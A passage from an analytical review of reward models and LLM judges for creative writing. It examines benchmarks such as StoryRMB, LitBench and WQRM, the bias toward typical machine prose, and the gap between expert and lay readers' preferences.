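Reward models show a similar preference on StoryRMB, which tests them on complete stories. Language models wrote all four stories in 624 of its items. In the other 509, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the three rejected ones. *StoryAlign* reports that existing reward models did significantly worse on the items with a human story.

The labels on those 509 items deserve some caution because the researchers assumed from the start that the human story, taken from WritingPrompts, was the best of the four. Annotators, who were students of English, only had to confirm this. The researchers dropped the 91 of 600 items that annotators marked as unsure. No machine story in the benchmark is labeled better than a human one, although the human authors were hobbyists and the machines included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

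Other readers saw much less difference between human and machine stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 WritingPrompts stories and 100 stories by five language models, without telling the raters which were which. On a five-point scale, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the machine stories 3.27, a difference that chance could easily produce. Of eleven qualities, only elaboration and authenticity differed reliably, and the machine stories scored higher on both. When a reward model prefers the machine story in StoryRMB, its choice may therefore conflict with an assumption that many readers wouldn't share, that the human story is better.

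*StoryAlign* also tests how well a language model judges stories. The researchers wanted to use the common method of having a language model score each story to grade new stories written for prompts from EQ-Bench, a public test of creative writing. They first tried the method on StoryRMB, where it picked the right story in 94% of the machine-only items but only 54% of the items with a human story.

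How bad 54% is depends on how many stories the judge compared at a time. *StoryAlign* describes the judge as scoring each story and selecting the best, which suggests a choice among four and a chance level of 25%. But the two accuracy figures would then combine to about 76% over the whole benchmark, which casts some doubt on that reading because the best score of any existing model was GPT-4o's 66.3%. If the judge compared two stories at a time, 54% is close to guessing. In either case, accuracy fell by 40 points when a person had written the preferred story. *StoryAlign* then uses the method only for machine-written stories, which seems right.

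In *StoryAlign*, the strong LLM judges were better at picking the preferred story when it stood out most for its fluency than when it stood out most for its creativity. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-3 and Qwen3-8B averaged 67% accuracy on the fluency items and 56.5% on the creativity items. The seven general reward models averaged 30.5% and 28.7%, a gap too small to mean much. They did worst on characterisation, at 23.8%, slightly below chance.

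### A taste for machine prose in general

The Synthetic Mirror scores suggest a broader bias than the common explanation, that language models prefer their own writing. GPT-4o wrote half of the machine paragraphs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other half. As judge, GPT-4o chose the author's paragraph over the machine's only 7.5% of the time. Even if it always chose its own paragraphs over the authors', it must have preferred Claude's prose to that of *New Yorker* authors at least 85% of the time.

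Tutone and colleagues also found that their LLM judge scored machine stories the same regardless of which model wrote them. It gave every story from the five models full marks for effectiveness, elaboration, fluency, originality, value and creativity. It gave the human stories lower and more varied scores.

The paper calls this a strong bias, and on most qualities it is. The judge put machine stories ahead by 0.70 points on novelty and 0.57 on fluency, while human raters put them ahead by 0.15 and 0.19. But on creativity, the gap was 0.10 points for the judge and 0.11 for the raters. The judge gave nearly every story close to the maximum score for creativity, which left little room for a gap.

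The judge also marked creativity differently from the human raters. The raters gave high creativity marks to stories they also found novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity marks correlated mainly with elaboration and were unrelated to its marks for surprise. On human-written stories, its marks for surprise were also unrelated to the raters' marks for surprise (Kendall's tau of 0.01).

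Tutone and colleagues then measured each story's perplexity, meaning how hard its wording was for the judging model to predict. The judge tended to give stories with less predictable wording lower marks on all eleven qualities, and the link was strongest for originality and novelty. Machine prose is usually easy for language models to predict, so a judge that favors predictable wording could score machine prose higher without identifying its source.

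### Do people prefer familiar text too?

Judges and reward models may have picked up this liking from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters have a "typicality bias", a tendency to favour familiar, predictable text. They cite psychological research in which people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed statements to be truer. They write the reward that raters give to a response *y* to a prompt *x* as

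$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability a base model assigns to it, and ε is noise. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its probabilities are a rough measure of how typical a response is. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally good responses.

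To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a collection of rated chatbot answers. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The researchers checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. With two different base models, the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. At the lower value, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than the other has about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

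Four more datasets gave similar results. The base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on dataset and model. The paper describes the excess over chance as 4 to 12 points, but for the summaries in one dataset it was as small as 1.6 points, which is within sampling error. These comparisons also do not control for correctness, and correct answers may be more predictable than wrong ones.

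Even in HelpSteer, α may not measure a bias. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing is often more predictable, so a rater who prefers the more predictable answer may be responding to real quality. None of the five datasets consists of creative writing. In ratings of stories from Tutone and colleagues, less predictable stories received slightly lower marks, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. Those correlations pool human and machine stories, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two.

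A preference of this size among raters could still lead a reward model to favor typical stories much more consistently than the raters do. Suppose raters choose the more typical of two good stories 59% of the time, and a reward model learns nothing else about stories. It will score the more typical story higher in every pair, because that is always the best prediction of the raters' choice. A policy trained against this reward model would then write a narrower range of stories.

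### Machine labels, surface cues and crowds

Some preference data is labeled by language models instead of people, which could pass the labeling model's taste on to a reward model. There is little evidence that this is the main cause of reward models' disagreement with expert writers. In UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, the preferred response was the more typical one in 57.5% to 60.2% of pairs. The range was similar in the second version of HelpSteer, which people labeled, at 56.2% to 60.8%. The Skywork preference data mixes human and machine labels, yet the Skywork model scored writing by *New Yorker* authors above machine writing.

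Reward models also exaggerate surface cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how closely features of a text tracked people's preferences and those of four reward models trained on the Skywork data. Where the link was much stronger in the models, training had probably magnified a weak pattern in the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists long answers and formatting habits among the biases that models learn from preference data, and describes both as easier to detect and reduce than flattery.

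Length and formatting can't explain much of GPT-4o's 7.5%, though. The prompts for the machine paragraphs in Synthetic Mirror specified a word count, and both texts in each pair are plain prose. General reward models also differ in the sentence rhythms they score highly. *StoryAlign* measured the kurtosis of sentence lengths, which is high when a story has many unusually short or long sentences. ArmoRM picked stories whose kurtosis was 24% lower than that of the benchmark's preferred stories, and the larger Skywork model picked stories 16% lower. Three other reward models picked stories between 1% and 6% higher.

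The people who label the training data are mostly crowd workers and chatbot users, not expert writers. The Writing Quality benchmark allows a rough test of whether this matters, because it compares the same judges with both groups. DeepSeek-R1 matched 57.0% of the crowd's choices on LM Arena and 39.2% of the professionals' rankings on LAMP-test. The other LLM judges also leaned modestly toward the crowd's choices and against the professionals' rankings.

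Crowd votes are also an imperfect record of taste. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that an answer's style can sway votes and is hard to separate from what users prefer. Voters may also mark down a good answer because it arrived slowly.

### When experts and ordinary readers judge the same pages

In the 2023 study *Art or Artifice?*, experts found that stories by language models passed three to ten times fewer creativity tests than stories by professional authors, according to *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026). The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) adds that assessments by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had almost no correlation with the experts', although the experts agreed only moderately among themselves. Those models are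 long out of date, and the more recent o3 matched the experts on 85.4% of pairs drawn from the same study.

In two more recent papers, experts and ordinary readers were given the same texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used the same writing task and the same 28 experts. Nearly all the experts had, or were studying for, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main graduate degree for creative writers in the United States.

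The experts wrote 150 excerpts of up to 450 words, three in the style of each of 50 well-known authors. They worked from 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts from the same material. Three experts then compared each pair of human and machine excerpts, without being told the source, and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. No expert judged their own work.

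In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a majority of experts chose the human excerpt as better written in 82.7% of pairs. The 131 lay judges, college-educated people recruited online, chose it in 44.0%. The paper reports that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing, but with 150 pairs, evenly split preferences could produce 44.0% by chance.

The 2025 paper recruited 516 general readers, enough to settle that point, but its results need translating. It reports them as odds ratios, such as 0.13 for experts judging quality, and describes these as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. The ratios compare the odds that readers choose the machine excerpt with the odds that they choose the human one. If *p* is the share of choices that go to the machine, then

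$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

Squaring the odds makes preferences look larger than they are. An odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to a *p* of 0.27, so experts chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time, or slightly under three times as often as the machine's. The 82.7% is higher because it counts majority decisions instead of individual ones. The same formula reproduces the paper's probabilities for its second experiment, in the lower half of this table.

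| Machine excerpts | Question | Experts choosing the machine | General readers choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted only | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | Better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned on the author's books | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |

Experts and general readers disagree about the same prose. General readers slightly favoured the machine's writing on quality (57%), and there were too many judgements for chance to explain the preference.

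The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges praised writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow. One complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, although Wallace is famous for them. Experts wrote longer explanations and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the emotion felt earned. Two experts comparing imitations of Ernaux faulted the same excerpt for explaining too much. The LLM judge that preferred the machine's version of the restaurant scene praised its clarity and flow, as the lay judges might have.

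### What changed after training on an author's books

For the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut each book into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. They left the passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate out of the training data. Each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt, which readers compared with the three human versions.

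The experts' preference reversed. They now judged the machine's excerpt better written 58% of the time (plausible range about 52% to 63%) and closer in style 74% of the time. General readers favoured the machine's excerpts by a wider margin than before. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words was $81.

Experts may have disliked the prompted excerpts because of specific traits that fine-tuning removed. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more confidently Pangram flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely experts were to choose it, while general readers showed no such aversion. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that effect and three measured features of style together for about a quarter, so most of the experts' aversion had other causes.

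They may also have recognised machine writing and marked it down for that reason. Nobody told them which excerpts were machine-written, but *StoryScope* cites research in which expert readers identified AI text with near-perfect accuracy. Fine-tuning would reverse the result under either explanation, since it removed both the habits and the clues that a machine wrote the text.

The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. The prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o alone and covered 30. The experts' 58% depends on only 30 fine-tuned excerpts. Some of the prose the readers admired may also have been memorised. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that the excerpts did not repeat passages from the training books, but *StoryScope* cites later work in which fine-tuning on literary books led models to reproduce memorised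 text.

The experiment shows that a reward model that always prefers the human author is a poor substitute for expert taste. It would get every pair right on Synthetic Mirror, but on the fine-tuned excerpts it would disagree with the experts more often than not.

### Is polished prose what most readers want?

Most people who ask a chatbot for a story aren't novelists, so a developer could reasonably argue that expert taste is the wrong target. If users enjoy clear, polished prose, a reward model that favours it is working as intended. The general readers' 57% gives this some support, and so does a quiz that the *New York Times* ran in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's.

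The quiz is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude, the AI model that wrote the competing versions, also chose the human passages, and that some of its choices weren't especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and charts, notes that short, isolated passages don't test whether a writer can sustain a piece, and predicts that longer ones will favour people for now. The 450-word excerpts don't test sustained writing either.

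Even at face value, these results show that general readers are almost evenly divided. GPT-4o preferred the machine-written text in 92.5% of its judgements on Synthetic Mirror. The human-written texts there were by *New Yorker* authors, while the general readers saw imitations by MFA writers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The researchers kept the original authors' passages out of the quality comparison because readers might have recognised them or found them online. But general readers would match GPT-4o's taste only if they liked Ernaux and her peers far less than they like MFA writers.

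LLM judges aren't especially good at predicting popular taste either. On LM Arena, they matched 55% to 60% of users' votes. Language models wrote both texts in each pair, so a general preference for machine prose doesn't help the judges choose between them.

Expert judgement is the better standard for fiction meant to stand beside published work, while users' votes are better for judging a birthday poem or a bedtime story. Neither standard justifies a reward model that nearly always picks the more polished text. If 57% of readers' choices go to polished prose, a product that always provides it will disappoint the readers who made the other 43%.

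## How much better are reward models trained on writing, and does the skill carry over?

Writing-specific reward models beat the best untrained judges by five to ten points when the test resembles their training data. Most of that lead disappears on tests from other sources. WQRM, which averages 74% on its own benchmark, does no better than guessing on StoryRMB.

The results depend a lot on where the labels came from. Paying readers to compare tens of thousands of stories side by side would be expensive, so each team found a substitute. One counted votes on a story forum, another used corrections by expert writers, and a third relied largely on language models to write the weaker story in each pair.

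### Votes on a story forum

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members post story ideas, write stories in reply and upvote the ones they like. Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. The training stories appeared before 2023 and the test stories later, so the two sets don't overlap.

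Vote counts reflect more than quality, because earlier stories have more time to collect votes and small counts may be due to luck. The researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). They kept a pair only if the vote counts differed by at least 25% and the more popular story was posted later, so a head start can't explain its lead. The longer story was still preferred in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the longer and shorter stories won equally often.

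To check whether the filters mattered, LitBench trained one-billion-parameter models on two looser versions of the data, containing 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs. Accuracy on the LitBench test levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times and at 70% without the length balancing. The model trained without length balancing picked the longer story in most pairs. The filtered data gave better results with a fraction of the pairs. However, the test pairs went through the same filters, so a model that favours long stories was bound to lose points. The experiment shows that the filters remove misleading cues, but it doesn't show that the remaining votes measure quality.

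The best scalar model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, reached 78% on the test pairs, and the best generative model did about as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest of ten untrained LLM judges at 73%, followed by GPT-4.1, o4-mini and two DeepSeek models at 70% to 71%. With 2,480 pairs, the sampling error is under two points, so the five-point lead is unlikely to be luck, though newer judges may have closed the gap. A Llama of the same size scored 58% as an untrained judge, about 20 points below the trained model.

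Other teams have since trained on the same pairs. *UniCreative* combined them with 6,000 greetings and raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, from 47.7% to 72.8%, about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 8-billion-parameter version rose from 68.8% to 80.7%. These figures presumably measure agreement with the votes. A caption in the paper describes them as agreement with proprietary judges, but the paper's scores for those judges match Fein and colleagues' table to the decimal place.

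In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 LitBench pairs, and it reached 79% accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs. Accuracy seems to rise quickly with size and then flatten near 80%.

Adding a small amount of LitBench to general training data helps much less. Li and colleagues included some LitBench pairs in a mixture of 60,000 that also covered chat, code, mathematics and safety. Their Qwen3-4B model's score on LitBench rose from 62.8% to 65.7%, while that of *UniCreative*'s Qwen3-4B rose from 66.6% to 79.6%. The teams used different training methods, so the mixture may not explain the whole difference.

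### What Reddit voters reward

*UniCreative* wrongly calls the LitBench labels expert annotations. Raychev and colleagues stress that the labels come from votes rather than direct comparisons of the two stories in each pair. A voter may have read only one of them.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what kind wins. The preferred stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing ones felt dry or confusing. In one pair, written for a prompt requesting a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, both stories have a twist, but the winner is funnier. In the winning story, a woman behind velvet curtains sings to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing story, Satan finally defeats God, and the fight turns out in the last line to have taken place in an asylum.

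The researchers also trained a simple model on 32 features that software had extracted from the stories, and it predicted the preferred story in 61% of held-out pairs. Inner reflection, self-aware storytelling and witty dialogue raised a story's chances, and long passages of world-building lowered them. So the votes partly reflect the writing, but they also reflect the tastes of one forum, where a joke in the last line does well and a slow, quiet story may not.

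Fein and colleagues acknowledge that an author's reputation, the time of posting and social dynamics affect votes too. In an earlier version of the paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) also say that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. A reward model trained on these votes could score 78% by learning what this group enjoys and still be of little use to a literary magazine.

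### Corrections by expert writers

To build WQRM (Writing Quality Reward Model), Chakrabarty and colleagues started with LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished), a collection of 1,282 fiction and non-fiction paragraphs by language models, each paired with a version that an expert writer edited. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long, with about eight edits each. The edited version counts as the better one, and both versions have a quality score from 1 to 10.

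The researchers trained on 1,000 of these pairs. Each pair gives up to four examples. In two, the model chooses the better version, with the order swapped between them, and in the other two it scores a single version. Training on both tasks worked best. After this training, ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, averaged 74.3% on the Writing Quality benchmark. OpenAI's o3, the best untrained LLM judge, averaged 64.3%.

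The same edits helped a far larger model less. Seven versions built on Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, averaged between 47.9% and 70.2%. The researchers suggest this may be because they trained the Llama models with a method that uses less compute and updates only a small part of the network. The headline score is also slightly inflated because it is the best of ten versions' scores on the benchmark itself.

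WQRM's ten-point lead over o3 comes from only two of the benchmark's five collections. One is LAMP-test, where the pairs come from the same source as the training data and WQRM scored 72.6% against o3's 41.4%. The other is Synthetic Mirror, which pairs *New Yorker* authors with machines. WQRM got 99.8% there and o3 67.7%. On the three remaining collections o3 did as well or better, without any training:

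| Collection | WQRM | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Art or Artifice | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| Style Mimic | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| LM Arena | 51.0% | 59.6% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues fairly describe WQRM as generalising strongly to Art or Artifice and Style Mimic. They say the same of all four collections outside LAMP, but WQRM's 51.0% on the 1,959 crowd votes of LM Arena is within the range of guessing. Training on experts' corrections taught it nothing measurable about which machine-written texts chatbot users prefer.

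### Stories that a machine made worse

StoryReward, the reward model in *StoryAlign*, was trained on far more data, with 93,729 pairs. Readers' behaviour decided only about 6% of the labels, although the paper presents the pairs as real-world human preferences.

| Source | Pairs | Preferred story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership on Douban, a Chinese site | about 6,000 | The one with more readers | A similar one with fewer |
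| Rewriting | about 30,000 | A person's story | A language model's rewrite of it |
| Guided continuation | about 10,000 | A continuation by a language model that saw how the author went on | A continuation by one that didn't |
| Machine pairs | the remaining 48,000 or so | The choice of a language model, or the work of a larger one | The other machine story |

The Douban stories had no prompts, so GPT-4o read each pair and wrote a premise that could have led to both. For the rewrites, the researchers wanted stories that stayed readable but had weaker plots, motives or style. But some of their instructions call for the opposite, such as making a plain passage more evocative and poetic or adding inner conflict. The result still counts as the worse story. This could teach a reward model to dislike ornate machine prose, as many expert writers do, but it could also teach the model to spot a rewrite.

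The researchers checked the assumption behind the rewritten pairs on 20 examples, and the one behind the guided continuations on another 20. Even if all 20 examples in a check had come out as expected, the true rate at which that assumption holds could be as low as about 86%.

The researchers first used the human authors' own continuations as the preferred stories. A reward model trained on those pairs scored under 30% on StoryRMB, where guessing gets 25%. They think it had learned to spot machine text by superficial differences between human and machine language. The guided continuations avoid this problem because a machine writes both stories in each pair.

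After training on the final data, the Qwen3-8B version of StoryReward scored 75.0% on StoryRMB, up from 53.5% before training and ahead of GPT-4o's 66.3%. The Llama version rose from 24.3% to 61.4%, still behind GPT-4o and Grok-3. Picking the best of four stories 75% of the time corresponds to picking the better of two about 91% of the time if the comparisons are independent (0.91³ ≈ 0.75), which is surprisingly high for literary taste. LitBench's models, trained on half as many pairs, scored 78%.

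One likely reason is that StoryReward's training data and test share assumptions. In both, a human-written story counts as better than a machine-written one. Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1 helped label the test, and models from the same two families helped produce the machine pairs for training.

The paper's ablations also suggest that readership counts contributed little to accuracy on this benchmark. Replacing the 6,000 Douban pairs with machine pairs lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.9%, which is within sampling error. Replacing the guided continuations lowered it by 2.2 points, and replacing the rewrites lowered it by 5.1.

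StoryReward also favors uneven sentence lengths. The kurtosis of sentence lengths was 12% higher in the stories it picked than in the correct answers. *StoryAlign* suggests that the model may treat this trait of human prose as a sign of quality.

### Leaving out part of the request

In *From Coarse to Fine*, Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without readers or editors. They start with a writing request that has several requirements, such as topic, tone, format and length. A language model answers the full request and then a copy with some requirements missing. The reward model learns to score the answer to the full request higher, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as LitBench's scalar models.

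The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write five answers to each of 550 requests, with between zero and four requirements missing. The more requirements an answer misses, the lower it should rank. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model put all five answers in the intended order for 78.0% of requests, compared with 79.4% for human annotators and 32.9% and 45.3% for two general Skywork reward models. The researchers state that their model beat every competitor on all three of their measures, but Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge without further training, scored slightly higher on this one, at 78.7%.

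Labels like these are cheap, and people reproduce almost the whole ranking. The labels are this reliable because they record whether an answer follows instructions, which is close to having a correct answer. Suppose a request is for a 200-word eulogy in a dry tone that mentions the sea. The method can train a reward model to detect a sentimental eulogy, and recognising tone is a useful part of literary judgement. But it provides no pair in which both eulogies are dry and only one is moving.

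Results from models trained against this reward are consistent with that interpretation. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100 on WritingBench, a test of writing across fields such as finance, law and literature. On LongWriter, another benchmark, a separate grade for reading experience rose by one to three points for four models and fell by about one point for Qwen3-8B, the strongest model before training.

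### Each model on the others' tests

Developers who want a reward model for a new kind of writing need to know how it performs with texts and readers unlike those in its training data. Published tests of this do not cover many cases.

| Reward model | LitBench | StoryRMB | LAMP-test | Style Mimic | Art or Artifice | Synthetic Mirror | LM Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench's best model | **78%** | – | 47.8% | 66.8% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% |
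| WQRM | – | 24.0% | **72.6%** | 67.3% | 80.6% | 99.8% | 51.0% |
| StoryReward (Qwen) | – | **75.0%** | – | – | – | – | – |
| Li and colleagues' Gemma3-12B | **69.6%** | – | – | – | – | – | 65.2% |
| Best untrained LLM judge | 73.1% | 66.3% | 41.4% | 68.7% | 85.4% | 67.7% | 59.6% |

*Bold marks a test that resembles the model's training data. Chance is 25% on StoryRMB and 50% elsewhere.*

WQRM's 24.0% on StoryRMB is the clearest failure. Its training paragraphs had at most 400 words, while StoryRMB's stories average about 3,000. It scored lowest, 16.6%, on the items where coherence decides which story is better. An expert editing a single paragraph removes clichés and needless explanation but has no plot to repair, so LAMP contains no examples of a story that becomes incoherent halfway through. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because WQRM judged the stories in Art or Artifice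 well, and those run from 1,500 to 3,000 words.

Fein and colleagues ran their best model on the Writing Quality benchmark. It did well only on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts, scoring 66.8%, level with WQRM, o1 and o3. On the four collections that include machine-written text, it scored between 47.2% and 53.8%. LitBench's training stories came from a forum for human writers, mostly before chatbots became common, and the model's skill seems limited to human writing.

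LitBench's model scores 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror, which is still an improvement in one respect, because it does not favour machine-written paragraphs as strongly as GPT-4o does. A policy trained against it would at least not start out being rewarded for sounding like a machine.

A model with little specialised training has the highest score on LM Arena. Li and colleagues' version of Gemma3-12B rose from 59.6% to 65.2%, and their Qwen3-4B from 55.5% to 61.2%. Their training mixture contained no LM Arena votes but many human judgements of chatbot answers, with written critiques for 12,000 of them. Gemma3-12B reached 61.9% when trained on the same mixture without the critiques. Broad data about chatbot users appears to be more useful than forum votes or expert edits for predicting what those users like in a poem or a story.

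There is even less evidence on transfer between languages. StoryReward's data combine Chinese and English stories, and *UniCreative*'s combine LitBench with greetings that are apparently in Chinese. Neither paper trains a reward model in one language and tests it in the other. WritingPreferenceBench has pairs in both languages, but *Beyond Correctness* did not test any of these writing-specific models on it.

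### Does WQRM just recognise machine prose?

In every LAMP pair, the worse text is a machine's draft and the better one has been edited by a human. A model could therefore learn to rank the pairs by detecting machine text, without learning to judge style. Pangram, a machine-text detector, scored 65.0% on the Writing Quality benchmark, and detection alone would be enough to explain WQRM's near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror.

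Detecting machine text can't explain all of WQRM's results, however. WQRM beat Pangram by 16 points on LAMP-test and by 20 on Style Mimic, where there is no machine text to detect. The Style Mimic result depends on the version of WQRM. The seven Llama models, trained on the same edits, scored between 35.6% and 54.3%, which means they mostly preferred the student's imitation or guessed.

WQRM's failure on StoryRMB also counts against the idea. A person wrote the correct answer in 509 of the 1,133 items. A model that reliably favoured human stories would get all of those right and score at least 45%. WQRM scored 24.0%, so whatever it learned about human prose did not carry over to long stories by hobbyists.

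*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested WQRM on new annotations, though Chakrabarty is a co-author, so the test isn't fully independent. Professional writers read 100 passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half written by OLMo language models, and marked whether individual phrases were original and made sense in context. The odds that a writer judged a phrase creative rose by 30% for each one-unit increase in WQRM's score for the whole passage. The writers found only about 7% of phrases original, and a 30% increase in the odds would raise a share of that size to about 9%.

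Pangram's scores showed no link with creativity, which suggests that WQRM measures more than whether a human or a machine wrote the text. But Pangram separated the human and machine passages perfectly, and the odds of a creative phrase were about half as high in the machine passages. Its scores should therefore have predicted creativity, unless the analysis had already controlled for who wrote each passage. If it did so for both Pangram and WQRM, the 30% is good evidence that WQRM measures taste.

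WQRM also has little basis for ranking good human prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this, and for a further analysis they added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by writing students, each scored 7.5, to the training data. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. The researchers consider this generalisation because the test covered more authors than the training data. But the training scores partly determined this ranking, since every paragraph by an award-winning author had been given a 10.

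### Choosing drafts that people prefer

The most practical test is best-of-n, in which the reward model picks one of several machine-written drafts and people judge whether it chose well. Because none of the drafts are by humans, recognising human prose doesn't help it choose.

Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 LitBench prompts. Their Llama reward model selected the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain chose between the two, with 10 to 13 people per pair. The workers agreed with the reward model 56.4% of the time. The 2025 version of the paper reports 57% agreement and 41% disagreement, and adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

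This is a modest result, because the best and worst of 64 stories are as far apart as the model's scores can put them. If the model had real skill with these stories, this comparison should have shown it most clearly. The lead over 50% could also be partly luck. There were about 460 judgements but only 40 pairs, and some pairs will have had a clear favourite. If the true share of readers who side with the model varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about

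$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20^2}{40} + \frac{0.25}{460}} \approx 0.04$$

or four points, which puts 56.4% only 1.6 standard errors above an even split.

To test StoryReward, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. StoryReward's pick was worse than those of other reward models in fewer than 30% of cases. This is better evidence of taste than StoryRMB provides, since one language model wrote every story and people ranked them all. But the competition was weak, since most general reward models do badly on StoryRMB. The paper also acknowledges that StoryReward has trouble finding the best of several good machine-written stories.

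In a second test, StoryReward again chose from 16 stories, this time written by a smaller Llama model for prompts from EQ-Bench. A language model graded the chosen stories. The picks of StoryReward's Qwen version averaged 2.72 and those of its Llama version 2.51, compared with 2.24 to 2.36 for the picks of five general reward models.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested WQRM with nine experienced writers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The researchers then used a language model they had trained on LAMP's edits to produce 20 revisions of each draft, and discarded any that WQRM scored below the original. For each draft, three of the writers ranked the original, a random remaining revision and the revision that WQRM scored highest.

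The revision chosen by WQRM had an average rank of 1.58 (lower is better), compared with 2.09 for a random revision and 2.26 for the first draft. Choosing among the revisions therefore helped more than revising did. The writers agreed with WQRM's ordering in 66% of comparisons. Some of that agreement didn't depend on fine distinctions, because after filtering, WQRM never scored a first draft above its revision. The revisions also imitated the edits WQRM was trained on, so the test was similar to its training data.

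The writers agreed with WQRM more often when its scores for two texts were further apart. When the gap was more than one point, they agreed 72.2% of the time, and above three points an individual writer agreed about 80% of the time. At half a point or less, agreement fell to 55%. A developer who uses WQRM to choose between two revisions with nearly equal scores therefore gains very little, and may do better to generate more revisions until one scores clearly higher.

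## Does it help to reason in words before judging?

Generative reward models can write a critique before giving a verdict, but two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether this helps. *Beyond Correctness* reports much higher accuracy for reward models that write out their reasoning, and concludes that judging subjective quality requires it. Fein and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered a generative model's accuracy on LitBench from about 78% to 72%.

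The models in *Beyond Correctness* first learned from stronger models' reasoning and then improved through reinforcement learning, while Fein and colleagues' model learned only by copying GPT-4.1's reasoning. Only Fein and colleagues compared similar models with and without reasoning.

### What *Beyond Correctness* compared

All three generative models in *Beyond Correctness* belong to one family, RM-R1, whose reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts. The four scalar models came from other developers and had different training data. The paper did not test an RM-R1 model trained to give a verdict without reasoning, so a difference other than reasoning could explain the gap between the two groups.

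Some individual scores also count against the conclusion. In English, the scalar RM-Mistral-7B matched RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning and is twice the size, and beat the smaller RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B by about six points. Only RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B clearly beat RM-Mistral-7B, and its score of 81.8% is in doubt. In Chinese, however, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B led RM-Mistral-7B by seven points.

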